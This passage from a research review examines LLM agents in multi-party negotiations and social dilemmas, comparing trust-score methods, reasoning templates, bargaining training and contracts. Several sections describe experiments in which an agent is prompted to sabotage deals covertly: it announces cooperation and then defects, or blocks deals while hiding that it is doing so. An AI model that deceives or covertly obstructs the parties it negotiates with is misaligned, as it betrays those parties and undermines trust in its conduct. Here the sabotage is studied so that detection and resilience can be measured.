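A saboteur's position also mattered in a simpler game. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents played a stag hunt. Hunting the stag earned each agent 10 points if all four did it and nothing otherwise, while hunting a hare always earned 3. One agent always announced "stag" and then hunted a hare. In one version, three agents could see only the messages of a central agent, and the researchers told them so. The honest agents chose the stag 28% of the time when the saboteur was at the edge and 13% when it was at the centre, compared with 24% in the same layout with no saboteur. Most of the lost cooperation therefore came from the layout or from knowing about it, and only a saboteur at the centre reduced it further.

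### How a blocking agent isolates one party

The blocking agent's prompt suggested isolating one party by pushing for deals that party would oppose but others might support. When the blocking agent chose which party to isolate, its proposals often stood out. Other GPT-4 agents noted in their private reasoning that only the environmental group was asking for something very different, and many repeated the majority's proposals instead.

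Sabotage was more effective when the blocking agent wanted some of the same things as Eventix and the ministry, the two parties with vetoes, because they could then adopt its proposals for their own reasons. In the later experiments of Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, the target was the workers' union. Hiring rules are worth up to 42 points to the union, while Eventix gains 17 points if the union gets no preference. If Eventix and the blocking agent agree on no preference, the union needs 50 of the remaining 58 points to reach its threshold.

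A deal can normally leave one party below its threshold, but no deal can satisfy the blocking agent, so a deal has to satisfy all five of the others. Eventix doesn't know this and may think a deal can pass without the union, so an offer that looks safe can fail. This requirement may explain part of the lower success rate, even if the blocking agent persuades nobody. The targeted party also scored lower, on average, in the final deals Eventix proposed.

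### Later experiments found less damage

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran the same variants with two other models, playing 20 games of each. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a feasible deal.

| Variant | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| Greedy environmental group | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Greedy lead party | 27% | 45% | 50% |
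| Two greedy beneficiaries | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| All greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Blocking agent picks its victim | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Blocking agent has a set target | 58% | 70% | 85% |

A greedy environmental group or a blocking agent didn't reduce the success rate of either newer model. GPT-4o mini went from 11 deals to 19 with two greedy parties, which is unlikely to be chance. Qwen2.5-72B's rise from 17 deals to 19 with one greedy party could easily be chance. A greedy lead party lowered the rate for all three models, though by only two deals for GPT-4o mini.

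Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that a single greedy party might prompt the others to concede earlier or form a broader coalition, but they did not test this. GPT-4o mini also had a lot of room to improve. When every party was compromising, its lead agent often found an acceptable deal and then abandoned it. A firm demand from another party may have made the lead agent less likely to do this.

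The results for blocking agents are not directly comparable with GPT-4's. In one of GPT-4o mini's games with a blocking agent, the final deal was counted as satisfying all six parties, which should be impossible when one of them prefers no deal to any deal. The researchers seem to have checked the blocking agent against an ordinary threshold, as if it were honest. This makes success easier, because a deal can still count if it leaves one honest party below its threshold. García and colleagues appear to have done the same, since up to 30% of their games with a blocking agent ended in a deal that satisfied all six.

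García and colleagues found a much larger effect of greed in ten games per variant. GPT-4o mini's successes fell from seven to none, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's fell from ten to three. García and colleagues don't say which party was greedy. The results would make sense if it was the lead party, because a greedy lead party playing alone also never succeeded.

Greed may do harm even when the success rate is higher. In the last round, the greedy environmental group scored about 25 points above the group's average with Qwen2.5-72B and about 13 points above it with GPT-4o mini. The agents may have reached more deals by letting one party take more.

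### Remembering who blocked earlier deals

In these experiments, the agents negotiate only once, so they can't use what they learn about a saboteur in later games. Sarker and colleagues instead had the same five parties negotiate 20 different projects in a row. One project is a permit scheme for freight hubs in Chicago, and the parties are a delivery company, the city's transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. The safety board is secretly the blocking agent in every game. Its prompt includes a warning that a party loses influence if the others see it as a constant blocker, so the board has a reason to hide its blocking.

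The parties take turns proposing deals for up to 15 rounds. A deal needs four of the five votes, so any honest party can block it when the safety board votes no. In the main setting, two of the four honest agents are hard bargainers, told to reject deals that barely clear their thresholds, and two are pragmatic deal-makers. In an easier-sounding setting, only one is a hard bargainer, but the scores also differ, so comparing the two settings doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer hard bargainers.

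After each game, every agent reads the public record and updates its private trust scores, which run from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5. The agents don't see the records of earlier games again, so these scores are their only memory. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of forming them:

- **Free-form judgement.** The agent chooses its own criteria and gives each party a signal from 0 to 1 for its conduct in that game.
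- **A rubric.** The agent calculates five measures, such as how often a party voted no when a deal failed by one vote, how much support its own proposals got, and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities. It chooses how to weight the measures, combines them into an obstruction score, and subtracts that from 1 to get the signal.
- **A beta reputation system.** The agent only counts good and bad actions, and a program calculates the trust score.

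With free-form judgement or the rubric, the agent combines its old trust score with the new signal:

new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × signal

The researchers set λ to 0.7, so an agent's previous trust counts for 70% of its updated trust and the new signal for 30%. If an agent starts at 0.5 and gives a party a signal of 0.2, its trust falls to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41. A second game with the same signal lowers it to 0.7 × 0.41 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.347. After five such games it would be about 0.25, so it takes repeated bad games to ruin a party's reputation.

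The beta reputation system first converts the counts for each game into shares. If an agent reports one good action and four bad ones, the game adds 0.2 to the good evidence, G, and 0.8 to the bad evidence, B. Before adding anything, the program multiplies the old totals by 0.9, so that older evidence gradually fades. Then

trust = (G + 1) / (G + B + 2)

After one such game, trust is 1.2 / 3 = 0.4. After two, G is 0.38 and B is 1.52, so trust is 1.38 / 3.9, or about 0.35. Converting counts into shares gives every game with any evidence the same weight, however many actions the agent lists.

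### The agents usually identify the blocking agent

Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning. An agent detects the blocking agent if it trusts that agent less than it trusts any honest party. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. By the fifth game in the main setting, the detection rate was between 82.5% and 100%, depending on the model and method.

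Averaged over all 20 games, the two methods that let the model calculate trust each worked best for one model and worst for the other. Free-form judgement scored about 98% with Gemini but 75–89% with Grok, while the rubric scored 96–97% with Grok but 74–77% with Gemini. The beta reputation system was more consistent, at 90–95% for both, so it may be the safest choice for someone who can't test which method suits their model.

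The beta system mostly identified the blocking agent by elimination. Under its instructions, voting no or bargaining firmly isn't a bad action in itself, so a careful saboteur leaves little evidence. Trust in the blocking agent stayed at about 0.42–0.51, close to where it started, while trust in the honest parties rose to 0.75–0.80.

Saboteurs may be harder to detect outside the experiment, where they might take turns, stop for a while, or behave well until an important deal comes up. Even within the experiment, a Grok saboteur was harder to detect than a Gemini one.

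### Trust scores alone don't produce more deals

Some agents got only their trust scores and a general definition of trust, while others also got guidance on using the scores. Voters with this guidance were told that an acceptable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best they could get, and that waiting for a persistent blocker to agree could leave them worse off than settling. Proposers were told to stop pursuing a vote they couldn't win and satisfy everyone else instead.

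The table gives the agreement rate for free-form trust and for two controls that replaced the real scores. Agreements counted even if they weren't feasible, but these two models respected their thresholds in the baseline games.

| | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47.0% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
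| Real scores only | 47.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| Real scores and guidance | 47.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| All scores fixed at 0.5, with guidance | 41.5% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 49.0% |
| Random scores, with guidance | 46.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% | 55.5% |

Without guidance, no method of forming trust raised the agreement rate by a statistically significant amount. With guidance, Grok's rate rose by 9 to 23 points across the three methods and two settings. The 23-point gain also increased the honest parties' average surplus by 45%. Gemini's rate did not rise significantly in the main setting and rose by at most 16 points in the other, even though its free-form trust scores were more accurate than Grok's. Most of that 16-point rise had already appeared without guidance.

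The controls test whether the guidance works by itself, since it could simply be encouraging agents to settle. When every score was fixed at 0.5, three of the four agreement rates were lower than those of agents with no trust scores. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) found a comparable effect in a game where agents only had to agree on a number and had no stake in which one. Groups of Qwen3-14B agents with no saboteurs among them reached a valid agreement in 75.4% of runs when their prompt described everyone as honest, but in 59.1% when it warned that there might be saboteurs. Telling agents to be suspicious can therefore reduce agreement if they don't know whom to suspect.

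Random scores with guidance didn't significantly change the agreement rate, but the estimates don't rule out an effect. With one hard bargainer, Grok reached deals in 55.5% of games with random scores, 10 points more than with no scores. Real free-form scores raised the rate by another 13 points, a significant difference. With the rubric, however, real scores led to deals in 58.0% of games, only 2.5 points more than random scores. Useful information about the other parties explains much of Grok's best result, but not necessarily all of its 23-point gain over no scores.

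### Measuring the trust–agreement gap

Guidance might help agents use their trust scores better, or it might change the negotiations so that agents form better scores. To separate these effects, Sarker and colleagues ran a replay test, in which they gave guided agents the scores that the same model had formed without guidance.

The trust–agreement gap is the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with a given set of scores, under the best possible instructions for using them, and the rate it actually reached. Nobody can try every instruction, so the true gap is unknown. But if any one instruction raises the rate, the gap must be at least that large. These are Grok's agreement rates with one hard bargainer:

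| Method | Scores only | Same scores, with guidance | New scores, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

For the beta reputation system, the gap is at least 30.5 points (66.0 − 35.5), so Grok could have avoided at least 47% of its failures with information it already had. Averaged over the three methods, guidance added 25.0 points with the old scores and 25.8 points when agents also formed new ones, so nearly all of the gain came from using the scores better.

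The largest gap is partly due to a low starting point. Grok reached deals in 45.5% of games with no trust scores, and its rate was 10 points lower with beta reputation scores and no guidance. Replaying the scores with guidance raised the deal rate by 16 to 20.5 points compared with having no scores.

With two hard bargainers, the replay test added only 3.5 to 8 points for Grok, which could be chance. The researchers didn't run the test for Gemini, but adding guidance made no significant difference. Gemini may still have used its scores poorly, because different guidance might have worked better.

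### Why deals still fail

In every game, the four honest parties could have passed a deal without the blocking agent's vote. In about 90% of Gemini's failed games in the main setting with trust scores, an honest party proposed a deal that suited all four, but one hard bargainer voted against it along with the blocking agent. This happened in up to 48% of Grok's failed games.

The hard bargainer had usually identified the blocking agent by then, but it noticed in only 0.8% of these cases that the blocking agent's vote made its own vote decisive. One agent predicted that two other parties would vote no and concluded that the deal "fails regardless". One of the two then voted yes, so the agent's own no vote defeated the deal.

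El Mir and colleagues saw agents make the opposite mistake after detecting a traitor. When all messages were public, the honest agents noticed the betrayal within one round. They still chose the stag in half of their decisions, even though the traitor never joined them and a hare would have earned 3 points. Llama and Qwen models mostly kept trying to cooperate, while Mixtral and DeepSeek models usually stopped permanently. In both experiments, the agents knew who the problem was but often failed to work out how to respond.

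Guidance helped Grok seek deals that could pass without the blocking agent's vote. Of the proposals the researchers analysed, at most 13% aimed to do this without trust scores, compared with 19–37% with scores and 41–52% with both scores and guidance. Grok's hard bargainers also rejected fewer deals that met their thresholds. Gemini's hard bargainers ignored or dismissed their trust scores in 74–94% of the cases where their vote made a deal fail.

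The hard bargainers were this stubborn partly because they were instructed to reject a merely acceptable deal by default and to settle only when they had good reason to think the others had nothing more to give. The guidance on trust gave them such a reason. The gap may therefore partly reflect how much that guidance weakens the instruction to hold out, as well as how well a model reasons about trust.

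The experiment also had no games without a blocking agent, so it can't separate the failures caused by that agent from those caused by the hard bargainers. Some models needed little help to reach a deal despite both. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning reached a deal in 94.5% of games without trust scores. Beta reputation scores with guidance didn't raise that rate, but they cut the average time to a deal from 7.0 rounds to 6.0.

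Trust scores can also make outcomes worse. When Grok 4.1 Fast played without reasoning, adding rubric scores and guidance reduced its agreement rate from 66.5% to 41.0% and roughly halved the honest parties' surplus, even though its agents identified the blocking agent 93.5% of the time.

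## Which instructions, reasoning steps and training help?

The guidance that helped Grok's agents act on their trust scores addressed one problem. Researchers have also tried more general aids, including a fixed series of reasoning steps before each move, private notes, and further training of the model. These are mostly meant to make an agent better at pursuing the goal it already has, whereas instructions to compromise, personality prompts and advice to ask for more are meant to change what it wants or how hard it pushes.

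### Five private steps before each move

In the six-party game of Abdelnabi and colleagues, an agent writes in a private scratchpad before it sends its public message. The full template has five steps:

1. **Score past deals.** The agent calculates its own score for each deal in the recent history.
2. **Infer preferences.** It considers what the other parties seem to want.
3. **Generate candidates.** It lists three deals that beat its own threshold.
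4. **Choose.** It picks a deal that is likely to achieve its goal.
5. **Plan.** It writes down possible next moves, which it gets back on its next turn.

The plan serves as a memory. Without it, an agent that sees only the last six contributions may forget that it meant to concede something, and so propose much the same deal again.

The earlier example of the developer, funder and residents shows how the steps can go wrong. Suppose the developer, A, lists the three deals above its threshold of 55: large/low (100 points), large/high (70) and small/low (60). If it chooses by its own score, it proposes large/low, and the residents refuse. It has no reason to pick large/high, the only deal all three can accept, unless it has worked out what the residents need.

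GPT-4 had a similar problem. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested six versions of the template on it, with about 20 games each:

| Steps in the prompt | Feasible deal | Deal that met all six thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| All five | 15% | 10% |
| All except candidates | 45% | 5% |
| All except candidates and planning | 28% | 4% |
| Preferences, choosing and planning | 81% | 33% |
| Choosing and planning | 60% | 15% |

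The full template did no better than no template. When GPT-4 had to generate candidate deals, it tended to favour those that scored higher for itself, and the lead party's proposals stopped improving for the group. The extra reasoning made the agents more self-interested, even though they were still told to compromise.

Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that inferring preferences and planning both help, but the evidence for each is weak. Removing the preference step from the best version of the template lowered the success rate from 81% to 60%, or about four deals. They removed planning only from a weaker version, where the rate fell from 45% to 28%. Either drop could be due to chance.

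The difference between 25% with no steps and 81% with the best three is too large to be chance. Picking the best of six versions can overstate how well it works, but GPT-4 also did well with this version on a reworded game (86%) and on three new ones (65–86%). However, those games had no comparison without the steps.

The older GPT-3.5 never reached a feasible deal without the steps and reached one in 20% of games with all five. Removing either the preference step or planning brought that rate back to zero. The steps barely improved its arithmetic, since 19% of its proposals were still below its own threshold, compared with 22% without them.

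### The replication with every combination

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four of the steps on GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-72B, with 20 games for each combination. They did not vary the choosing step. With none of the four steps, GPT-4o mini reached a feasible deal in 65% of games, its best result, and Qwen2.5-72B in 95%, tied for its best. With the combination that had worked best for GPT-4, GPT-4o mini reached a deal in 55% of games and Qwen2.5-72B in 90%.

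Averaging over the combinations gives a fairer test of each step than any single pair, because each average then covers 160 games:

| Step | GPT-4o mini, with step | GPT-4o mini, without | Qwen2.5-72B, with step | Qwen2.5-72B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score past deals | 43.1% | 51.9% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Infer preferences | 52.5% | 42.5% | 86.3% | 88.1% |
| Generate candidates | 46.3% | 48.8% | 86.9% | 87.5% |
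| Plan | 46.9% | 48.1% | 89.4% | 85.0% |

No step clearly helped or hurt either model overall. The largest difference, 10 points for GPT-4o mini when it inferred preferences, could be due to chance.

Breaking down that average shows a stronger pattern. When GPT-4o mini also scored past deals, inferring preferences raised its success rate from 31% to 55%. When it didn't score them, the rate was 50% with the preference step and 54% without. Perhaps adding up its own points draws an agent's attention to its own interests, and thinking about the others corrects for that. GPT-3.5's collapse without the preference step would be consistent with this explanation, because it was scoring past deals too. But the pattern emerged only after the results were in, so confirming it would take a new experiment.

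Planning has slightly more support than the other steps, in that two newer models also did better with it, as GPT-4 had. In the exact comparison that Abdelnabi and colleagues used, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 60% of games with planning and 45% without, and Qwen2.5-72B in 90% and 80%, although each difference is only two or three deals. The comparison that had favoured inferring preferences showed no difference for either newer model.

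A bad combination of reasoning steps can make a model much less successful. GPT-4o mini succeeded in one of 20 games when it scored past deals, generated candidates and planned, but did not infer preferences. In 90% of those games, its lead agent never proposed an acceptable deal. Qwen2.5-72B, however, succeeded in 90% of games with the same steps.

A suitable set of steps made GPT-4 much more successful in 2023, but there is no good evidence that any of the steps helps newer models in general. The two studies may disagree partly because Abdelnabi and colleagues had not published their reduced templates, so Carrasco Pollo and colleagues wrote their own. The original scoring script also wrongly counted the lead party's last readable deal when that party's final answer was unreadable. In addition, newer models often reason in writing without being asked, so their answers may include reasoning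 even when the prompt contains no steps.

Qwen2.5-72B's 95% is evidence that a model can do without the reasoning template. But all 16 combinations kept the instruction to compromise, so the result doesn't show whether models need social scaffolding.

### Notes and plans in two-party negotiation

*PieArena* tests a more elaborate aid, though only with two parties. Before each message, the agent reasons privately in two steps. In the first, it updates a record of both sides' offers, the best package the other side has proposed, and how much the other side seems to value each issue, marking which of these judgements are guesses. In the second, it sets a goal for the round and drafts an offer. Its instructions are to concede on issues that matter little to it and a lot to the other side, and to object if the other side retreats from its best earlier offer.

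Thirteen models negotiated a job offer against copies of themselves, 20 times with the aid and 20 times without. The researchers measured each deal's joint surplus as a percentage of the highest possible, and pairs of business students averaged 87.4%. Without the aid, six models did significantly worse than the students, but none did with it. Six models also did significantly better with the aid than without it. GPT-5 had little room to improve and went from 96.0% to 97.0%.

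These averages leave out games that ended without a verified deal, which requires both sides to submit identical and permissible terms. Counting those games as zero surplus changes the picture for the six models that improved:

| Model | Verified deals out of 20, without → with aid | Surplus per deal | Surplus per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 → 20 | 80% → 90% | 76% → 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18 → 18 | 84% → 93% | 76% → 84% |
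| ERNIE 4.5 | 16 → 16 | 81% → 89% | 65% → 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 → 16 | 81% → 90% | 72% → 72% |
| Grok 3 | 19 → 15 | 85% → 96% | 81% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 → 12 | 75% → 86% | 75% → 52% |

With the aid, Gemini 2.5 Flash made better deals but eight fewer of them, so its average game was worth almost a third less. Some of the lost deals may have failed because the paperwork didn't match rather than because the parties disagreed, but its principal would still have had no usable contract.

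The aid had mixed side effects when different models negotiated with each other. It made some models better at submitting the final terms in the required format. With the aid, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of correct submissions rose from 61.9% to 72.0%, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 68.3% to 74.5%. Most other models were already close to 100%.

Arithmetic got worse with the aid for several weaker models. In negotiations with more than one issue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly calculated what a deal was worth to it 80.0% of the time without the aid and 56.8% with it. Grok 3 Mini fell from 80.6% to 62.5% and o4-mini-high from 95.8% to 83.5%, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 100%. The researchers suggest that the notes and plans gave the models too much text to handle along with the scoring rules and the conversation.

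GPT-4.1 also made worse decisions. The share of its multi-issue deals that were worse than its BATNA rose from 3.2% to 10.4%. Better notes about the other side do little for a principal if the agent then accepts a deal it should have refused.

In a separate test, keeping notes without planning significantly helped three of the 12 models, while notes and planning together helped six. As with the five-step template, though, adding a step did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained significantly from notes alone but not from the combination.

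The aid also made little difference to GPT-5 when it haggled with business students over the price of a property. GPT-5 took 62% of the surplus with the aid and 58% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

In *PieArena*'s games between models, either both sides had the aid or neither did. A principal can improve only its own agent, so it also needs to know how the aid performs against an opponent without it. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues used a suitable method in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They studied agents dividing items that each side valued differently, and they treated each agent as a strategy that a player could choose. They then estimated how the strategies performed against one another and looked for equilibria, in which no player would gain by switching agents. The same method could show whether a reasoning aid is still worth having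 once everyone else has it.

### Reasoning about which group to join

Some negotiations depend on which parties team up. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, designed a prompt called Coalition-of-Thought for choosing teammates. They tested it with six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which sorted themselves into teams to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The experiment did not test bargaining over a deal.

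An agent comparing its current team with another one goes through five steps. It lists the members' abilities, looks for gaps and overlaps, estimates how well each team would perform, considers the effort of coordinating, and states which team it prefers. One agent can move in each round, for up to 30 rounds.

Guo and colleagues tested how often agents formed Nash-stable teams, meaning that no agent would rather join another team or work alone. They ran 400 episodes in each of six conditions. The teams were stable in 73.2% of episodes with Coalition-of-Thought, 58.4% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 41.8% when the agents only stated a preference. Within Coalition-of-Thought, considering gaps and overlaps contributed most, and removing that step lowered the rate by 7.8 points.

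The formula for a team's value raises doubts about what this stability means. It takes the team's best score in each of the three skills, averages them, and subtracts a coordination cost:

value = average of best scores − 0.15 × (team size)^1.3

Each member's share is the team's value divided by its size. Using the published scores, the first GPT-4 agent is worth 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57 on its own. The best possible pair is worth 0.75 − 0.37 = 0.38, or 0.19 for each member, and larger teams do even worse. Every agent gets at least 0.51 alone, so by this formula the only stable arrangement is for all six to work alone.

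Yet in an episode that the paper presents as stable, one agent joins a team of two. This is probably because the researchers tested stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, three times for each option, and taking the majority answer. The 73.2% therefore measures how often agents were content to stay, not how often staying was in their interest by the formula. Coalition-of-Thought did make the agents more consistent. When asked again, they gave the same preference 86% of the time, compared with 64% under the simplest prompt. The accuracy of the teams' answers also rose from 72% to 81%, so the prompt may have helped agents find useful partners even if the formula doesn't explain why.

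Nash stability considers only whether one agent would gain by changing its choice alone, so even a sound measure of it would miss an important threat in multi-party negotiation, that agents may abandon a deal together. When any two of the developer, funder and residents can pass a deal, some pair can always do better by switching to another one. Better reasoning can help the agents notice this, but it can't make any of the deals stable.

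### Training models to reason

Training can build reasoning into a model so that it doesn't need a template. One comparison comes from Carrasco Pollo and colleagues, who ran the six-party base game with Llama 3.3 70B and with a version of it that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its R1 model. The original model reached a feasible deal in 60% of games, but none of its deals met all six thresholds. DeepSeek's version reached a feasible deal in 90% of games, and 65% of games ended in a deal that met all six thresholds.

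The rise from zero games to 13 out of 20 is far too large to be chance, and it came even though DeepSeek wasn't trained for negotiation. Both models played the same game with the same instructions to compromise. A smaller DeepSeek model, based on Qwen, reached 95% and 55%. Reasoning often made models less cooperative in social dilemmas, but in this game, where even a selfish agent needs a deal, models with more reasoning training found deals that suited everyone.

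### Training small models to hold firm

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained a model specifically to bargain. They argue that the habits of a friendly assistant make it a poor delegate, because it reveals its principal's private information and gives in at the first resistance. In their reinforcement learning method, SocialRL, the model plays many negotiations, and training makes choices that lead to higher rewards more likely. They applied it to Qwen3-4B, a small model, which they compared with GPT models.

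The training covered six kinds of negotiation. In Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo, two players divide items. Craigslist and Marketplace are negotiations over a price, Job Interview over five terms of employment, and Calendar over a meeting time. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each. For the two price games, they first trained those copies on example negotiations so that they had some bargaining behaviour to improve.

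The only reward comes at the end and depends on what the agent got for its principal. For a buyer, it is

reward = (highest price − agreed price) / (highest price − lowest price)

In Marketplace, the highest price is the most the buyer would pay and the lowest is the least the seller would accept. If those are $100 and $60, the buyer earns 0.75 by buying at $70 and nothing by buying at $100 or failing to agree. The agent therefore gains from rejecting a poor offer only if a better one follows.

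The rewards for dividing items and for job interviews also allow for how difficult the negotiation is. Let z be the agent's score as a share of its maximum, and m its score in a reference deal that is reasonably fair and efficient. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), the reward is

r = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)]

A score of 0.6 earns a reward of about 0.64 when the reference is 0.5, but only 0.35 when it is 0.8. The model therefore learns to do well relative to what was realistically available.

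The results are average rewards on scenarios that the model had not seen in training:

| Negotiation | Before training | After training | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.663 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.559 |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579 | 0.590 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.643 | 0.702 |
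| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.389 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.708 |

Each trained model beat the original in its own type of negotiation, and together they matched GPT-5.2's average. GPT-5.5 was clearly ahead overall. The abstract's claim that the small model matches or exceeds the GPT-5 family is therefore too strong, at least if the family includes GPT-5.5.

The biggest gains came in price bargaining, where the model learned to make lower opening offers as a buyer. After training, 78% of these offers were below its target price, compared with 3% before. The buyer's and seller's rewards in these games add up to 1 for any deal within the range, so the buyer gains only what the seller loses, and training both sides can't make both better off. The multi-issue games allow joint gains, but the improvements there were smaller.

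Hua and colleagues also combined the six specialists' skills in a single model, which averaged 0.627. A faster method recovered 92.6% of the specialists' average advantage in 60 further training steps. This suggests that one small model can learn several kinds of bargaining, at least the kinds it was trained on.

They then returned to the idea behind the five-step template, that an agent should think about the other side. In their version, the agent infers what the other side wants, acts, and predicts the reply. This helped only when they trained the model on examples of the reasoning. Training on the full reasoning worked better than training on the actions alone in every type of negotiation they tested. Better results were associated with predicting the other side's next action, but not with inferring what it wants. This fits Cosentino and colleagues' finding that agents often know what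 the other side wants but don't get a better deal as a result.

All six kinds of negotiation have two parties. The software can run games with more players, such as Werewolf and Avalon, but the tests did not include them. Hua and colleagues describe earlier training for negotiation as even narrower, usually limited to one kind of interaction such as two-party price bargaining.

These skills may not carry over to multi-party negotiation. Training in one kind of negotiation helped most in kinds with a similar structure, and skills from the most unusual kinds did not transfer at all. Voting, vetoes and shifting coalitions would be new to these models. Firmness could also backfire, as it did in Sarker and colleagues' games, where hard bargainers voted with a saboteur against deals that met their own thresholds.

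## Do binding rules work better than instructions?

A principal can choose the prompt and training of its own agent, but not those of the other parties' agents. A binding rule applies to everyone and changes what each choice is worth, so even an agent that acts only to raise its own score does better by cooperating.

### How a contract changes a dilemma

In the three-player public goods game of Tewolde and colleagues, for example, each player has 1 point, and contributing it gives every player, including the contributor, half a point. A player who keeps its point is therefore 0.5 points better off whatever the others do, even though all three do better if everyone contributes (1.5 points each) than if nobody does (1 each).

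Suppose the players sign a contract that charges anyone who doesn't contribute 0.6 points, which the other two share equally. One player's payoffs are then:

| Others who contribute | No contract: contribute | No contract: keep | Contract: contribute | Contract: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| One | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

With the contract, contributing is better by 0.1 in every row, and if everyone contributes, nobody pays the charge. Any charge above 0.5 makes contributing the better choice.

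However, the contract needs all three signatures. If only two players commit to contributing, each gets 1 point, the same as if nobody had contributed, while the third gets 2. A blocking agent could therefore defeat the contract by refusing to sign, but Tewolde and colleagues did not include such an agent.

### Four mechanisms and one theorem

They compared contracts with three other mechanisms:

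- Under repetition, the same players meet again and see each other's recent moves. Another round followed with a probability of 0.8, which means four more rounds on average. A free-rider gains 0.5 once, but loses 0.5 in every later round if the others stop contributing for good.
- Under reputation, players change partners every round and see what their new partners did before. A fuller version also shows how those partners' earlier opponents had behaved, so a player can tell free-riding from justified punishment.
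- Under mediation, players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its plan in advance. It might contribute for everyone if all three delegate, and for nobody otherwise. Refusing to delegate then earns at most 1 point, and delegating along with the others earns 1.5.
- Under contracts, players agree on payments to each other that depend on their moves. The payments redistribute points without creating any.

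Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation among purely self-interested players. If some outcome is better for everyone than an equilibrium such as universal defection, each mechanism can sustain the better payoffs. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. The guarantee is weaker for the simpler version of reputation, because it may rest on threats that players would not want to carry out.

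But universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, because a player who expects everyone else to reject the contract and defect gains nothing by doing otherwise. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but finding out whether models will achieve it requires an experiment.

### Contracts did best and reputation did worst

The same six model set-ups played the same four social dilemmas under each mechanism, again instructed to maximise their own points. Welfare again runs from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the calculated result if users kept switching to the models that scored best.

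| Mechanism | Average welfare, four games | Public goods game, points per player | Welfare after better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.23 | 1.05 | not calculated |
| Simpler reputation | 0.32 | 1.09 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.44 | 1.00 |

Repetition beat contracts in the trust game, 0.89 to 0.78 on the same scale, and trailed them only narrowly in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.77 to 0.84. The biggest gap was in the public goods game, the only one with three players, where contracts scored 0.88 and repetition 0.33. One likely reason is that a player in that game can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the third player. The number of players can't be the whole explanation, since repetition also did poorly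 in the two-player traveler's dilemma.

Each agent drafted a contract, and then all of them voted, approving as many drafts as they liked. The draft with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random, but it took effect only if every agent accepted it. The agents drafted and voted on mediators in the same way, and then each decided whether to delegate to the winning one.

This process makes up for some bad drafting, because a group needs only one good draft. In the public goods game, 94% of draft contracts made contributing at least as good as free-riding, no matter what the others did. Mediation worked less well, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to delegate to the winning mediator.

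A contract can raise the group's total and still be bad for one party. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have scored if everyone had defected. Qwen3 averaged 1.78, more than it would have scored if everyone had cooperated. Claude's results varied widely between repetitions, so its average is uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

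Reputation did poorly because the models rarely rewarded good conduct. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history. They defected 80–100% of the time against a partner who had just defected. Most models other than Gemini also defected in 50–100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, so many players had a bad record from the start.

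The fuller version of reputation, which gave more information, did less well than the simpler one, and showing a longer history in the prisoner's dilemma tended to reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) also reports that longer recall erodes cooperation in repeated games with histories of up to 80 rounds. For repetition, however, results in the prisoner's dilemma barely changed between two and four rounds of history.

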